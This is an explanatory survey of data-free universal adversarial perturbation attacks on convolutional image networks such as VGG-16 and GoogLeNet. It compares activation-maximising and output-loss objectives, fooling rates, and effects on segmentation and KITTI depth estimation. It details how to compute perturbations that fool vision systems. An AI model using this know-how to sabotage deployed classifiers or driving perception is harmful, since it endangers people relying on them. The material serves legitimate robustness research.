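# Adversarial attacks that maximise hidden-layer activations in convolutional networks

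## Convolutional networks and universal perturbations

An activation-maximising attack adds a small computed pattern to an image so that the hidden layers of a convolutional network respond as strongly as possible. The exaggerated responses pass from layer to layer and often change the label the network assigns to the image.

Researchers run such attacks to measure robustness, which is how well a classifier's answers hold up when the image changes by less than a person would readily notice. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *TRM-UAP*, present their version as an efficient way to evaluate robustness. Unlike the better-known attacks, which push the network's final answer away from the right one, an activation attack works only on the layers before that answer, so it needs no labelled photographs and usually no photographs at all.

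### From pixels to class scores

A network receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image. One of these networks, VGG-16, is a good example because it is about as simple as convolutional networks get.

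A convolution layer moves a small block of weights (a filter) across the grids. At every position it multiplies each number under the filter by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Filters in VGG-16 cover 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, so in the first layer each sum runs over 27 products:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b

A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image. It therefore produces one new grid, called a feature map, with high numbers wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at some angle. A layer has many filters and stacks their feature maps, and each map is one channel of the layer's output. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 channels, which hold about 3.2 million numbers for a single image. Filters in the second layer then run across all 64 channels, just as those in the first ran across three colours.

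Apart from the bias, a convolution is a linear operation, and any chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single one. Networks avoid this by applying a non-linearity after each convolution. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces each convolution output z with max(0, z), so 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes 0. Each position in a feature map is a unit, and the value after the non-linearity is that unit's activation.

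*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) scores a layer by its average activation after the ReLU. These activations are never negative, so negative values cannot cancel out strong responses elsewhere in the average.

The alternation of linear step and non-linearity fits on one line, as Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, write it:

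xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖxₖ + bₖ)

Here xₖ is the input to layer k, Wₖ and bₖ are its weights and biases, and φ is the non-linearity. A convolution fits the formula because one can write it as a very large matrix.

VGG-16 also shrinks its feature maps at five points by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block. Units deeper in the network depend on larger parts of the image. Two stacked 3-by-3 layers cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, three cover 7 by 7, and pooling enlarges the patch further.

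After the last convolution come three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum over all the numbers in the layer before. The first two have 4,096 units each. The third has 1,000, one per class, and its outputs are the class scores. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₀₀₀))

For three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the predicted label is the class with both the highest score and the highest probability. Every layer between the image and the class scores is a hidden layer.

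### The perturbation and its limit

The perturbation, written δ, has the same shape as the image. Adding it to an image x, number by number, gives the attacked image x + δ. A limit on its size keeps the change hard to see:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10

The expression on the left is the max-norm, the largest absolute value in δ. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, no colour value may change by more than 10, so a mid-grey pixel at 128 stays between 118 and 138. This limit is about 4% of the scale in each direction. Mopuri and Garg count both directions together and get just under 8% of the data range.

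Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the figure of 10 in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, where they compare it with the largest value in an image, which averages about 250. They call the result "quasi-imperceptible" and print examples in which most people would take the attacked photograph for the original.

The max-norm limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. A perturbation can therefore change all 150,528 values by the maximum amount, and a large share of them reach that limit during the computation.

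### Gradient steps on the input

Training a network means adjusting its weights to improve an objective, such as the fit between its class scores and the true labels. The training program computes the gradient of the objective, which is the rate at which the objective changes with each weight, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the objective. It uses the chain rule to compute all these rates in one backward pass through the layers.

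The same backward pass can go one step further, to the numbers in the input. An attack uses this. It holds the weights fixed, starts from a random δ within the limit, and repeats two operations:

δ ← δ + η · ∇J(δ)

δ ← min(10, max(−10, δ))

J is the objective the attacker chooses to increase, ∇J is its gradient with respect to δ, and η is the step size. The second line clips any value beyond the limit.

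A single unit with two inputs illustrates this. Let its weights be 2 and −1 and its bias 0, and let δ start at (1, 1), where the activation is 2 − 1 = 1. The gradient of the activation is (2, −1), so a step with η = 0.5 moves δ to (2, 0.5), where the activation is 3.5. Further steps continue in the same direction until clipping stops δ at (10, −10), where the activation is 30. The objective itself sets no limit on δ, and Mopuri and Garg make the same observation about their own objective, which has no optimum value.

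If the sum had started below zero, the ReLU would have returned 0 for that input and every slightly different one, so the gradient would also have been zero. An inactive unit gives the attack no direction to move in, at least until changes elsewhere in δ bring its sum above zero.

### Universal or image-specific, white-box or black-box

An image-specific attack computes a new perturbation for each image, which requires access to a network each time. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient step, and projected gradient descent, which takes many, normally work this way.

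A universal perturbation (UAP) is a single δ for all images. The attacker computes it once, and from then on attacking an image means adding δ to it. If f(x) stands for the label that the network predicts for image x, the aim is

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most images x

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that universal perturbations exist and computed theirs from training images. A data-free attack computes δ without any images from the network's training distribution. In their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) stress that a universal perturbation takes little computation to apply once it has been found. It is also harder to make effective than a perturbation for a single image, because the same pattern has to work on images as different as a beach, a dog and a teapot.

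Tests also differ in which networks they use. The attacker computes δ on the surrogate network, and the target network then receives the attacked images. A test is white-box if the surrogate and target are the same network and black-box if they differ. A perturbation that still works in a black-box test is said to transfer. Papers often print the results as a grid, with surrogates down the side and targets along the top, so the white-box results lie on the diagonal.

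Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, regard white-box results as an upper bound on what an attack can achieve and black-box results as the better guide to real-world exposure. However, black-box tests are usually less strict than the term suggests. They point out that the surrogate and target models in their own experiments were trained on the same dataset, so transfer between them shows that a perturbation works across architectures, but not that it would work on a wholly unknown system.

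### The networks and the test images

A handful of networks recur in almost every paper on these attacks:

- AlexNet has five convolution layers followed by fully connected ones, and 60 million weights in all, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe it. Some papers use CaffeNet, a close relative, in its place.
- VGG-16 and VGG-19 have 13 and 16 convolution layers in a single chain, each with the three fully connected layers described above.
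- GoogLeNet, from Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, has 22 layers with weights, most of them in inception blocks made of parallel branches. Only one fully connected layer follows.
- ResNet-152 has 152 layers, nearly all in residual blocks, which add their input to their output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, also end it with one fully connected layer.

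These networks were still the standard test set when Lee, Song and Son (2025) used them in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, along with four others, including DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v3. Using the same networks makes papers from 2017 and 2025 roughly comparable, but it also means that most of the evidence concerns designs from 2012 to 2015.

The attack papers use copies of these networks already trained on the part of ImageNet used in an annual recognition contest, the ILSVRC. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes and a separate validation set of 50,000, with 50 photographs per class and one true label for each photograph. Attack papers normally report results on the validation set. Some of the classes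 are very similar, since 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds.

### What the fooling rate counts

The standard measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds δ:

fooling rate = (number of images with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)) / (number of images)

On the ImageNet validation set, one percentage point stands for 500 changed labels.

The true label appears nowhere in this formula. A changed label is therefore not the same thing as an error, and the two can come apart in both directions. Suppose a network classifies ten images and gets seven right, and that δ then has these effects:

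| Images | Label without δ | Label with δ | Counts as fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | the same | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | yes |
| 1 | wrong | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | a different wrong one | yes |

Six of the ten predicted labels have changed, so the fooling rate is 60%. The network now misclassifies five images instead of three, so its error rate has risen from 30% to 50%. The fooling rate is therefore different from both the error rate and the loss of accuracy, which is 20 percentage points.

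The gap is widest for networks that already make many mistakes. AlexNet's top-1 error, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is not the true one, was 39.7% on the test images of the 2010 contest, so for about four images in ten a changed label could not have produced a new error. Mopuri and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that an attack should be judged by the change it causes, not by how good the network was beforehand. A poor classifier that gives the same answers with and without δ gets a low fooling rate, which they consider correct because the classifier is robust.

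The fooling rate also weights every change of predicted label equally. Szegedy and colleagues show a Siberian husky next to an Eskimo dog to illustrate how fine the distinctions between ImageNet classes can be. Changing a prediction from husky to Eskimo dog counts as much as changing it from husky to teapot.

Zero is also the wrong baseline for a fooling rate, because random noise changes some labels. When Mopuri and colleagues added noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the share of labels that changed ranged from 8.4% (VGG-19) to 12.9% (CaffeNet). Only the part of a fooling rate above that level is due to the computed pattern.

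### The line of methods

The first two methods below came from the same group at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Other data-free attacks appeared alongside them with different objectives, such as PD-UA, which raises the network's uncertainty. The methods that work through the responses of hidden layers are these:

- 2017, Fast Feature Fool (Mopuri and Garg): raises the average activation of many convolution layers together, without any images.
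- 2018, GD-UAP (Mopuri and colleagues): measures each layer by the overall magnitude of its activations, and extends the attack to image segmentation and depth estimation.
- 2023, TRM-UAP (Liu and colleagues): works on the values before the ReLU, raises the positive ones relative to the negative ones, and leaves out the deepest layers.
- April 2025, IntriUAP (Yan and Tian): steers the disturbance arriving at each linear layer towards the direction which that layer amplifies most.
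- June 2025, PSP-UAP (Lee and colleagues): returns to the activation objective, with random crops of the perturbation itself, mixed with noise, standing in for images.

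## Hidden-layer objectives and output-loss objectives

The gradient steps in the previous section work for any objective J. This objective depends on the class scores for an output loss and on hidden-layer responses for an activation objective, where any change in the predicted label is a side effect.

### Following the two gradients back to the pixels

The usual output loss is cross-entropy. For an image x with label y it is

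J_out(δ) = −log p_y(x + δ)

where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to y. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls, so raising it drives the network away from y. For a universal perturbation, the attacker averages J_out over many images.

The backward pass starts at the class scores. The derivative of J_out with respect to the score of class i is pᵢ, minus 1 if i is y. For the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class as y, the derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. The attack should therefore lower the first score and raise the other two, mainly the score of the closest rival, the second class.

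To carry these rates back through a layer, the program multiplies them by the layer's transposed weights. At each ReLU it sets the rates of inactive units to zero. For a simple chain of n layers, the gradient at the pixels is

∇J_out = W₁ᵀD₁ … Wₙ₋₁ᵀDₙ₋₁Wₙᵀ(p − e_y)

Here Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of layer k and a 0 for each inactive unit, and e_y is a vector with a 1 at class y and 0s elsewhere.

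A one-layer activation objective can be as simple as the average of the N activations in layer k when the network receives δ alone:

Jₖ(δ) = (a₁(δ) + … + a_N(δ)) / N

Every unit now has the same rate, 1/N, and the backward pass starts at layer k:

∇Jₖ = W₁ᵀD₁ … WₖᵀDₖ(1/N, …, 1/N)

This formula involves no class and no layer after k. Backpropagation for cross-entropy starts from a gradient with one negative entry, for the class to avoid, whereas for the activation objective every entry is the same positive number.

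The matrices Dₖ also differ between the two formulas. In J_out they mark the units that are active for x + δ, the input the network receives during the attack, whereas in Jₖ they mark the units active for δ alone, an input with values between −10 and 10 that the network never receives in use.

Cross-entropy also has a weakness, which is that the images hardest to misclassify contribute least to its gradient. If the network gives y a probability of 0.999, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is at most 0.001 in magnitude, so the image contributes almost nothing. Once the predicted label has changed, the derivative for y's logit moves towards −1, and the image keeps contributing to the gradient even though it is already misclassified.

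### What each objective needs

| | Cross-entropy | Activation of a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Label | the true label, or the network's prediction without δ | none |
| Images | yes, real or artificial | optional |
| Layers | all, including the classifier head | those up to the chosen layer |
| A different task | a loss suited to the new output | the same objective |

The classifier head, the last part of the network, turns features into class scores. IntriUAP is the clearest example of a hidden-layer attack that works with access to only part of a network. Yan and Tian report that its success rate falls by only 4% when the attacker can access just half of the network's linear layers.

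The right-hand column describes only the objective, and a complete attack usually needs a little more than that. Mopuri and colleagues decide when to stop GD-UAP by measuring the fooling rate on 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a dataset unrelated to ImageNet. This check requires some images and the network's predictions on them, although the images are not used to compute the gradient.

### The output-based universal attack of 2016

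Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not use cross-entropy. Their algorithm works with the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes:

1. Collect a set of training images, normally 10,000 (about ten per class), and set δ to zero.
2. Take the next image x and compare the predicted labels for x and x + δ. If they already differ, go on to the next image.
3. If they are the same, find the smallest extra perturbation r for which x + δ + r gets a different label. The group's earlier DeepFool method finds an approximate r.
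4. Add r to δ and bring the result back within the limit. For the max-norm, this means clipping.
5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on the set. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

The algorithm needs images for steps 2 and 3, but not their true labels, because it compares the network's predictions only with each other. With the usual limit of 10, its fooling rates on the validation set were 93.3% for CaffeNet, 78.3% for VGG-16, 77.8% for VGG-19, 78.9% for GoogLeNet and 84.0% for ResNet-152.

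Adding up corrections for individual images could easily have produced a δ that worked on none of them. "Universal adversarial perturbations" attributes its success to decision boundaries near different images facing similar ways. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the nearby boundary, and in CaffeNet most of these directions lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector built from the 100 strongest directions changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from the whole image space.

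The fooling rate depends heavily on the number of images. With only 500 images, one for every two classes, the rate on GoogLeNet was just over 30%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were impressed that so few images could affect so many unseen ones. Mopuri and Garg considered this dependence the method's main weakness, since an attacker is unlikely to have the training data.

### Over-firing features without an image

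Fast Feature Fool uses no images, so it has no label to flip. Instead, it feeds δ itself to the network and adjusts it to make the convolution layers respond as strongly as possible, combining the layers by multiplying their average activations. The aim is to make filters respond to patterns that are absent. Filters in the next layer then receive these false signals and produce more. Mopuri and Garg argue that by the last layer the network should have become "impartial (undiscriminating)" towards the original image.

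The results were 80.9% on CaffeNet, 56.4% on GoogLeNet, 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19, well above random noise and well below the 2016 attack. However, Fast Feature Fool took about two minutes to compute for GoogLeNet, while the output-based attack with 10,000 images took nearly four hours on the same graphics card.

### GoogLeNet with and without data

GD-UAP kept the over-firing idea and improved both the measure of a layer's response and the optimisation. Mopuri and colleagues then gave it and the 2016 algorithm the same three kinds of input and compared their fooling rates on GoogLeNet:

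| Input during the computation | GD-UAP | Output-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 58.62% | no convergence |
| Random noise in the range of image values | 71.44% | 10.56% |
| Real training images | 83.54% | 78.5% |

The middle row shows the widest gap. Uniform random noise, used directly as the perturbation, changes 10.29% of GoogLeNet's labels, so the output-based attack learned almost nothing useful from the noise images. The perturbations it found moved noise images across a decision boundary but had little effect on photographs.

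The bottom row is less representative because GoogLeNet is the only one of the six networks in the study on which GD-UAP with real images beat the 2016 attack. On VGG-16, GD-UAP reached 77.8% and the 2016 attack 78.3%, but on ResNet-152 GD-UAP reached only 66.7%, compared with 84.0%. On these figures, an attacker who has the training images has no general reason to prefer the activation objective.

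### Swapping ImageNet and Places-205

An attacker without the training images could still use other photographs. Mopuri and colleagues tested this with Places-205, a collection of scene photographs in 205 categories. They used 10,000 Places-205 images to run the output-based attack on networks trained on ImageNet, and used ImageNet images to attack networks trained on Places-205. GD-UAP used only noise.

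| Network | Trained on | Output-based attack, images from the other dataset | GD-UAP, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 73.09% | 87.02% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 28.17% | 71.44% |
| CaffeNet | Places-205 | 77.21% | 88.61% |
| GoogLeNet | Places-205 | 52.53% | 83.37% |

The wrong photographs cost the output-based attack about 20 percentage points on the ImageNet version of CaffeNet and about 50 on that of GoogLeNet.

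A related experiment in the Fast Feature Fool paper gives weaker support than it first appears to. Mopuri and Garg computed perturbations for networks trained on ImageNet and applied them to the same architectures trained on Places-205. On VGG-16, the fooling rate changed by 18.9 points for the output-based perturbation and by only 4.0 for Fast Feature Fool, but the output-based perturbation started from a much higher rate. If both rates fell, the output-based perturbation still changed about 59% of the labels on the new network, compared with 43% for Fast Feature Fool.

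### Segmentation and depth estimation

An activation objective does not involve classes, so it should also work on networks that do not classify. Mopuri and colleagues tried GD-UAP on two other tasks without changing the objective or the algorithm's settings.

Semantic segmentation assigns a category to every pixel. The standard score is mean intersection over union (mean IOU): for each category, the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over all categories. To measure fooling in the same spirit as for classifiers, they compared the network's output with δ to its own output without δ:

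generalised fooling rate = 1 − mean IOU(output with δ, output without δ)

With no data, the rate ranged from 37% on a segmentation network based on ResNet-101 to 80% on one based on AlexNet. Random noise gave rates of 9% to 14%. GD-UAP with noise images cut the mean IOU with the true segmentation from 46.2% to 10.4% for the AlexNet-based network and from 74.9% to 58.7% for the ResNet-based one.

Depth estimation is a regression task. The network predicts a distance for every pixel, so an attack has no labels to flip. The test used two versions of Monodepth, a network that estimates depth from a single image, on street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. A common measure of accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. For the version built on ResNet-50, this share fell from 82.9% to 68.8% with a perturbation computed from no data, and to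 46.0% with one computed on noise images. Predicting the training set's average depth at every pixel would score 63.8%. The version built on VGG was more robust, scoring 65.8% with the perturbation computed on noise images.

Which perturbation did the most damage depended on the measure. One computed from real KITTI images left 70.8% of the ResNet-50 version's pixels within the threshold, so by that measure it was much weaker than the one computed from noise. But it raised the squared relative error, which weights large mistakes heavily, to 10.3, compared with 3.3 for the noise-based one and 1.1 for no attack. It disrupted the predictions for fewer pixels but caused larger errors, often making the network miss nearby objects altogether.

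These experiments show that one objective can serve three tasks. Output-based attacks may also work on these tasks, since an attacker can write a loss for segmentation or depth, and others had already done so for segmentation. GD-UAP's practical advantage is that it doesn't need such a loss.

### Why strong responses might change a label

The over-firing argument does not show that stronger activations will change the label. They do so only if they change some class scores more than others, and the activation objective does not ensure this. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, each feeding a different class, and an image gives them activations of 5 and 3. If δ adds 10 to both, the activations become 15 and 13 and the label stays the same, but if it adds 4 and 10, they become 9 and 13 and the label changes. With 1,000 classes and millions of units, an even disturbance is unlikely,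 but whether it is uneven enough to change the label has to be measured.

Mopuri and colleagues measured how far δ moves each layer's response to a real image, relative to the size of the original response:

relative change at layer k = ‖aₖ(x + δ) − aₖ(x)‖₂ / ‖aₖ(x)‖₂

The double bars with a 2 stand for ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. In VGG-16 this relative change grew steadily with depth, as the idea of an accumulating disturbance predicts. They then averaged it over 1,000 images at the input to the classification layer, the last fully connected layer, and set it beside the fooling rate:

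| Perturbation | Relative shift at the classification layer's input | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62% |
| GD-UAP, no data | 0.867 | 45.47% |
| GD-UAP, noise images | 1.142 | 63.08% |
| GD-UAP, real images | 3.169 | 77.77% |

A shift of 1.142 means the change is larger than the original response. The order of the rows supports the explanation, although four perturbations on one network are a small sample. The figure for random noise also looks doubtful, because a shift of 0.06% is unlikely to change one label in twelve.

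Both measurements concern x + δ, while the data-free objective sees only δ. The two would be linked in a simple way if the network were locally linear, meaning that the response to a sum is roughly the sum of the responses. Writing h for the output of the last convolution layer:

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + h(δ)

In that case the change on a real image, h(x + δ) − h(x), would roughly equal h(δ), so maximising the response to δ alone would maximise the change on every image.

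The ReLU can break this link even in a single unit. Suppose δ contributes 20 to the unit's sum and the image contributes −50. On its own, δ produces an activation of 20. But the ReLU turns both the image's sum of −50 and the combined sum of −30 into 0, so adding δ to the image doesn't change the unit's activation.

Mopuri and colleagues compared the lengths of h(x + δ) − h(x) and h(δ) in VGG-16. The two were not close to equal, so the network is not locally linear in this sense, but they were strongly correlated, and they think the attack works through this correlation. However, the values come from successive points during the computation of δ, and both lengths tend to grow as it proceeds, which would produce some correlation by itself. The correlation also does not show that, of two finished perturbations, the one with the longer h(δ) will change more labels.

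Adding noise in the range of image values raised GD-UAP's fooling rate by about ten points on average, which fits this account. The noise puts the network's units in a state closer to the one a photograph produces, so the objective measures the real effect of δ more accurately.

### Class scores without real photographs

Later work shows that much of the apparent dependence of output-based attacks on the right images came from the 2016 algorithm used in the comparisons.

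Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, computed perturbations that push images towards a chosen class, such as sea lion. For each image, their loss raises the score of that class until it exceeds every other score by a set margin. With photographs from Places365, a larger relative of Places-205, the perturbations changed 76.4% of GoogLeNet's labels, averaged over eight target classes. With ImageNet's own training images, the figure was 77.7%. The 2016 algorithm reached only 28.17% with Places-205, so most of its drop in performance after the change of dataset was avoidable. Plain white images and Gaussian noise gave worse results, so using photographs still helped.

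A year later the group did without photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, introduced Cosine-UAP, which treats the class scores for an image as one long vector s and lowers the cosine similarity between the vectors with and without δ:

J_cos(δ) = s(x) · s(x + δ) / (‖s(x)‖₂ ‖s(x + δ)‖₂)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. For scores of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), it is 0.2. The formula uses only the full list of scores, without true or predicted labels.

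Cosine-UAP used jigsaw images, which are artificial patchworks of smooth areas with varying detail, instead of photographs. Its white-box fooling rates were 91.1% on AlexNet, 87.6% on GoogLeNet, 89.5% on VGG-16, 86.8% on VGG-19 and 65.4% on ResNet-152. The average, 84%, is about 20 points above GD-UAP with noise images and slightly above the 2016 attack with real images. An output objective can therefore be both data-free and strong. It can also be fast, as optimising a perturbation took about a minute.

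The different objectives don't explain all of the 20-point gap, because the two methods also used different artificial images in place of photographs. When Zhang and colleagues ran Cosine-UAP on Gaussian noise, its average fell to 67.9%, only about three points above GD-UAP. On GoogLeNet it reached 48.7%, compared with 10.56% for the 2016 algorithm and 71.44% for GD-UAP. The choice of artificial images mattered more here than the choice between class scores and hidden layers.

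Later activation attacks outperform Cosine-UAP on average. In the white-box comparison by Lee and colleagues, TRM-UAP averages 86.4%, the data-free version of AT-UAP 88.0% and PSP-UAP 90.0%. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents AT-UAP, which is designed to work with or without real data. The ranking depends on the network. PSP-UAP is 20 points ahead of Cosine-UAP on ResNet-152 but six points behind it on GoogLeNet.

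### The dominant label

Universal perturbations tend to send very different images to the same few labels, even though the algorithm is not given any target labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this by drawing an arrow from each class to the label that most of its attacked images received. For GoogLeNet, the arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows within a cluster pointed to the same label. They hypothesised that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

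Zhang and colleagues tested this hypothesis on VGG-16, where one of their perturbations made the network label 90.1% of all validation images "brain coral". If brain coral filled that much of image space, random changes should often produce that label too. They applied random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the labels, but only 50 of the 50,000 images (0.1%) were labelled brain coral. They also computed perturbations from images of a single class. This hardly reduced the fooling rate, but the dominant label changed with the class they used, which the size of a fixed region cannot explain. They assume that the number of images sent to a label should be proportional to the size of its region, which the 2016 paper does not state.

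Their own explanation comes from feeding δ to the network by itself. The classes that score highest for δ alone are almost exactly those that score highest, on average, for the attacked images. This suggests that the network responds mostly to δ when given x + δ, although a person sees the photograph x with a faint pattern over it.

Zhang and colleagues compared each layer's response to x + δ with its responses to x alone and δ alone. In the first few layers, the response to x + δ was closer to the response to x, but in most later layers it was closer to the response to δ. The similarity to δ and the fooling rate rose together as δ was computed. GD-UAP's perturbations gave similar results, though δ was somewhat less dominant in the last few layers.

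The group's earlier paper had found the same pattern in the correlations between score vectors. When a universal perturbation δ targeted the class "sea lion", the scores for the attacked image correlated closely with those for δ and hardly at all with those for the original photograph. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the image behaves like noise added to the perturbation. Untargeted perturbations dominated the image less strongly, and image-specific ones did not dominate it. In the image-specific case, the image's own features had more influence, and δ had an effect only in combination with that image.

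This finding helps close the gap in the over-firing argument. If δ dominates the deep layers, the response to δ alone is a reasonable guide to the response to x + δ, even in a network that is far from linear. The finding also explains how the disturbance can be uneven enough to change a label, since δ itself pushes the network towards particular classes.

Optimising dominance directly is still not the best approach. When Zhang and colleagues maximised the similarity between the scores for δ and for x + δ, using real training images, the fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 80.2%. Moving the scores for x + δ away from those for x raised it to 90.2%. The two objectives performed equally well on GoogLeNet.

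Two perturbations computed separately for VGG-16 failed to change the labels of 1,282 and 1,307 validation images, respectively. The two groups shared 1,028 images, whereas about 34 would be expected by chance. The resistant images tended to contain strong edges and repetitive patterns, which may produce responses large enough to compete with those of δ.

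## Measuring how strongly a layer responds

A hidden layer can produce millions of activations, which an activation objective must reduce to one number. The choice of measure determines which units the attack strengthens most.

### Mean activation and L2 norm

Fast Feature Fool uses the mean of a layer's activations after the ReLU, and GD-UAP uses their Euclidean length ‖a‖₂, also called the L2 norm. If every activation doubles, both measures double. They differ when some units respond more than others:

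| Activations of four units | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.83 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 |

For a given mean, the L2 norm is highest when a single unit produces the whole response. With N units, the highest value is √N times the lowest, or about 1,800 times in the first layer of VGG-16.

The derivative of the mean is 1/N for every active unit, while the derivative of the norm is aᵢ/‖a‖₂. For activations of (3, 1, 0, 0), the derivatives for the two active units are 0.25 each with the mean, and 0.95 and 0.32 with the norm. Gradient steps on the norm therefore mostly strengthen the units that already respond strongly to δ.

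Mopuri and colleagues compared the two measures using real training images and the same improved optimisation for both:

| Network | Mean | L2 norm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 88.35% | 91.54% | 3.19 |
| VGG-16 | 72.68% | 77.77% | 5.09 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.43% | 66.68% | 1.25 |

The norm won on all three networks, although the gain on ResNet-152 is small for a comparison without repeated runs.

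The norm's advantage is less clear when δ is the only input. In that setting, GD-UAP beat Fast Feature Fool by two to four points on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet but trailed it by two to three points on VGG-16 and VGG-19. GD-UAP also had better optimisation, so the norm may not have helped on the VGG networks.

Later work, including PSP-UAP by Lee and colleagues, still used the norm. Liu and colleagues write the objective of Fast Feature Fool with an L2 norm, although the formula in Mopuri and Garg uses the mean.

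### Units below zero

Both measures ignore units below zero, which pass back no gradient. The attack therefore treats a unit at −0.1, which needs only a slight increase to become active, the same as one at −50.

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, tested how much these missing gradients matter. They used image-specific attacks on an output loss, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and nine other networks as targets. Randomly zeroing more of the gradient made the attacks transfer less well. Replacing the ReLU's zero derivatives with 1 improved transfer, and replacing all of them worked best.

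Max-pooling has a similar effect, since a 2-by-2 window passes the gradient back to only one of its four inputs. Wang and colleagues' final method replaces both derivatives with smooth substitutes in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. It raised the success rate of projected gradient descent from 36.9% to 70.7% on DenseNet and from 16.3% to 35.4% on Inception-v3. Missing gradients clearly weaken these attacks, but the experiments don't cover universal perturbations or activation objectives.

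### TRM-UAP's ratio

TRM-UAP changes the objective instead of the backward pass. It works with pre-activations, the values z that a convolution layer produces before the ReLU, and splits them into two vectors. One, z₊, keeps the positive values and has zeros elsewhere, and the other, z₋, does the same for the negative values. The layer's score is

r = ‖z₊‖₂ / ‖z₋‖₂^α

Keeping only the positive values is exactly what the ReLU does, so the numerator is GD-UAP's L2 norm. Only the denominator is new, and the weight α sets how much it counts. The attack maximises the logarithm of the ratio:

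log r = log ‖z₊‖₂ − α log ‖z₋‖₂

Its derivative is z/‖z₊‖₂² for a positive unit and α|z|/‖z₋‖₂² for a negative one. For pre-activations of 3, 1, −1 and −2, with α = 1, the two objectives compare as follows:

| Pre-activation | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of log ‖z₊‖₂ (GD-UAP) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative of log r (TRM-UAP) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

GD-UAP's objective ignores the last two units, whereas TRM-UAP's pushes all four upwards.

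According to Liu and colleagues, a step should move a unit from a tiny negative value to a tiny positive one. The unit then counts in the numerator, and later steps keep increasing it. The attack can thus activate more units as well as strengthen those already active.

The derivatives push hardest on the units furthest below zero, which are the least likely to become active. A unit just below zero gets only a weak push, and crosses zero mainly because it is so close. The attack also can't move units independently, because they all depend on the same δ.

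With α = 1, doubling every pre-activation in a layer leaves the ratio r unchanged, so r measures only how far the positive values outweigh the negative ones. The same doubling raises r when α is below 1 and lowers it when α is above 1. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5 for VGG-19, 1.0 for AlexNet and VGG-16, 1.3 for GoogLeNet and 1.5 for ResNet-152. They give no rule for choosing α, so anyone testing a new network would have to tune it.

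To measure what the negative term contributes, they computed perturbations on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet with and without it, and tested them on all five networks. The term raised the fooling rate by roughly 8 to 18 points. The positive term covered the same layers in both versions, so this is fairly direct evidence that values below zero are useful. But the evidence comes only from the two networks with the highest α, and the gain could be smaller on AlexNet or the VGG networks.

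### Response and disturbance

The size of a layer's response to an attacked image doesn't measure how much the attack changed that response. Suppose an image gives two units activations of 5 and 0, and adding the perturbation δ changes these to 0 and 5. The mean and L2 norm of the activations stay the same, but the next layer receives a very different signal. The difference between the two responses, (−5, 5), has an L2 norm of 7.07.

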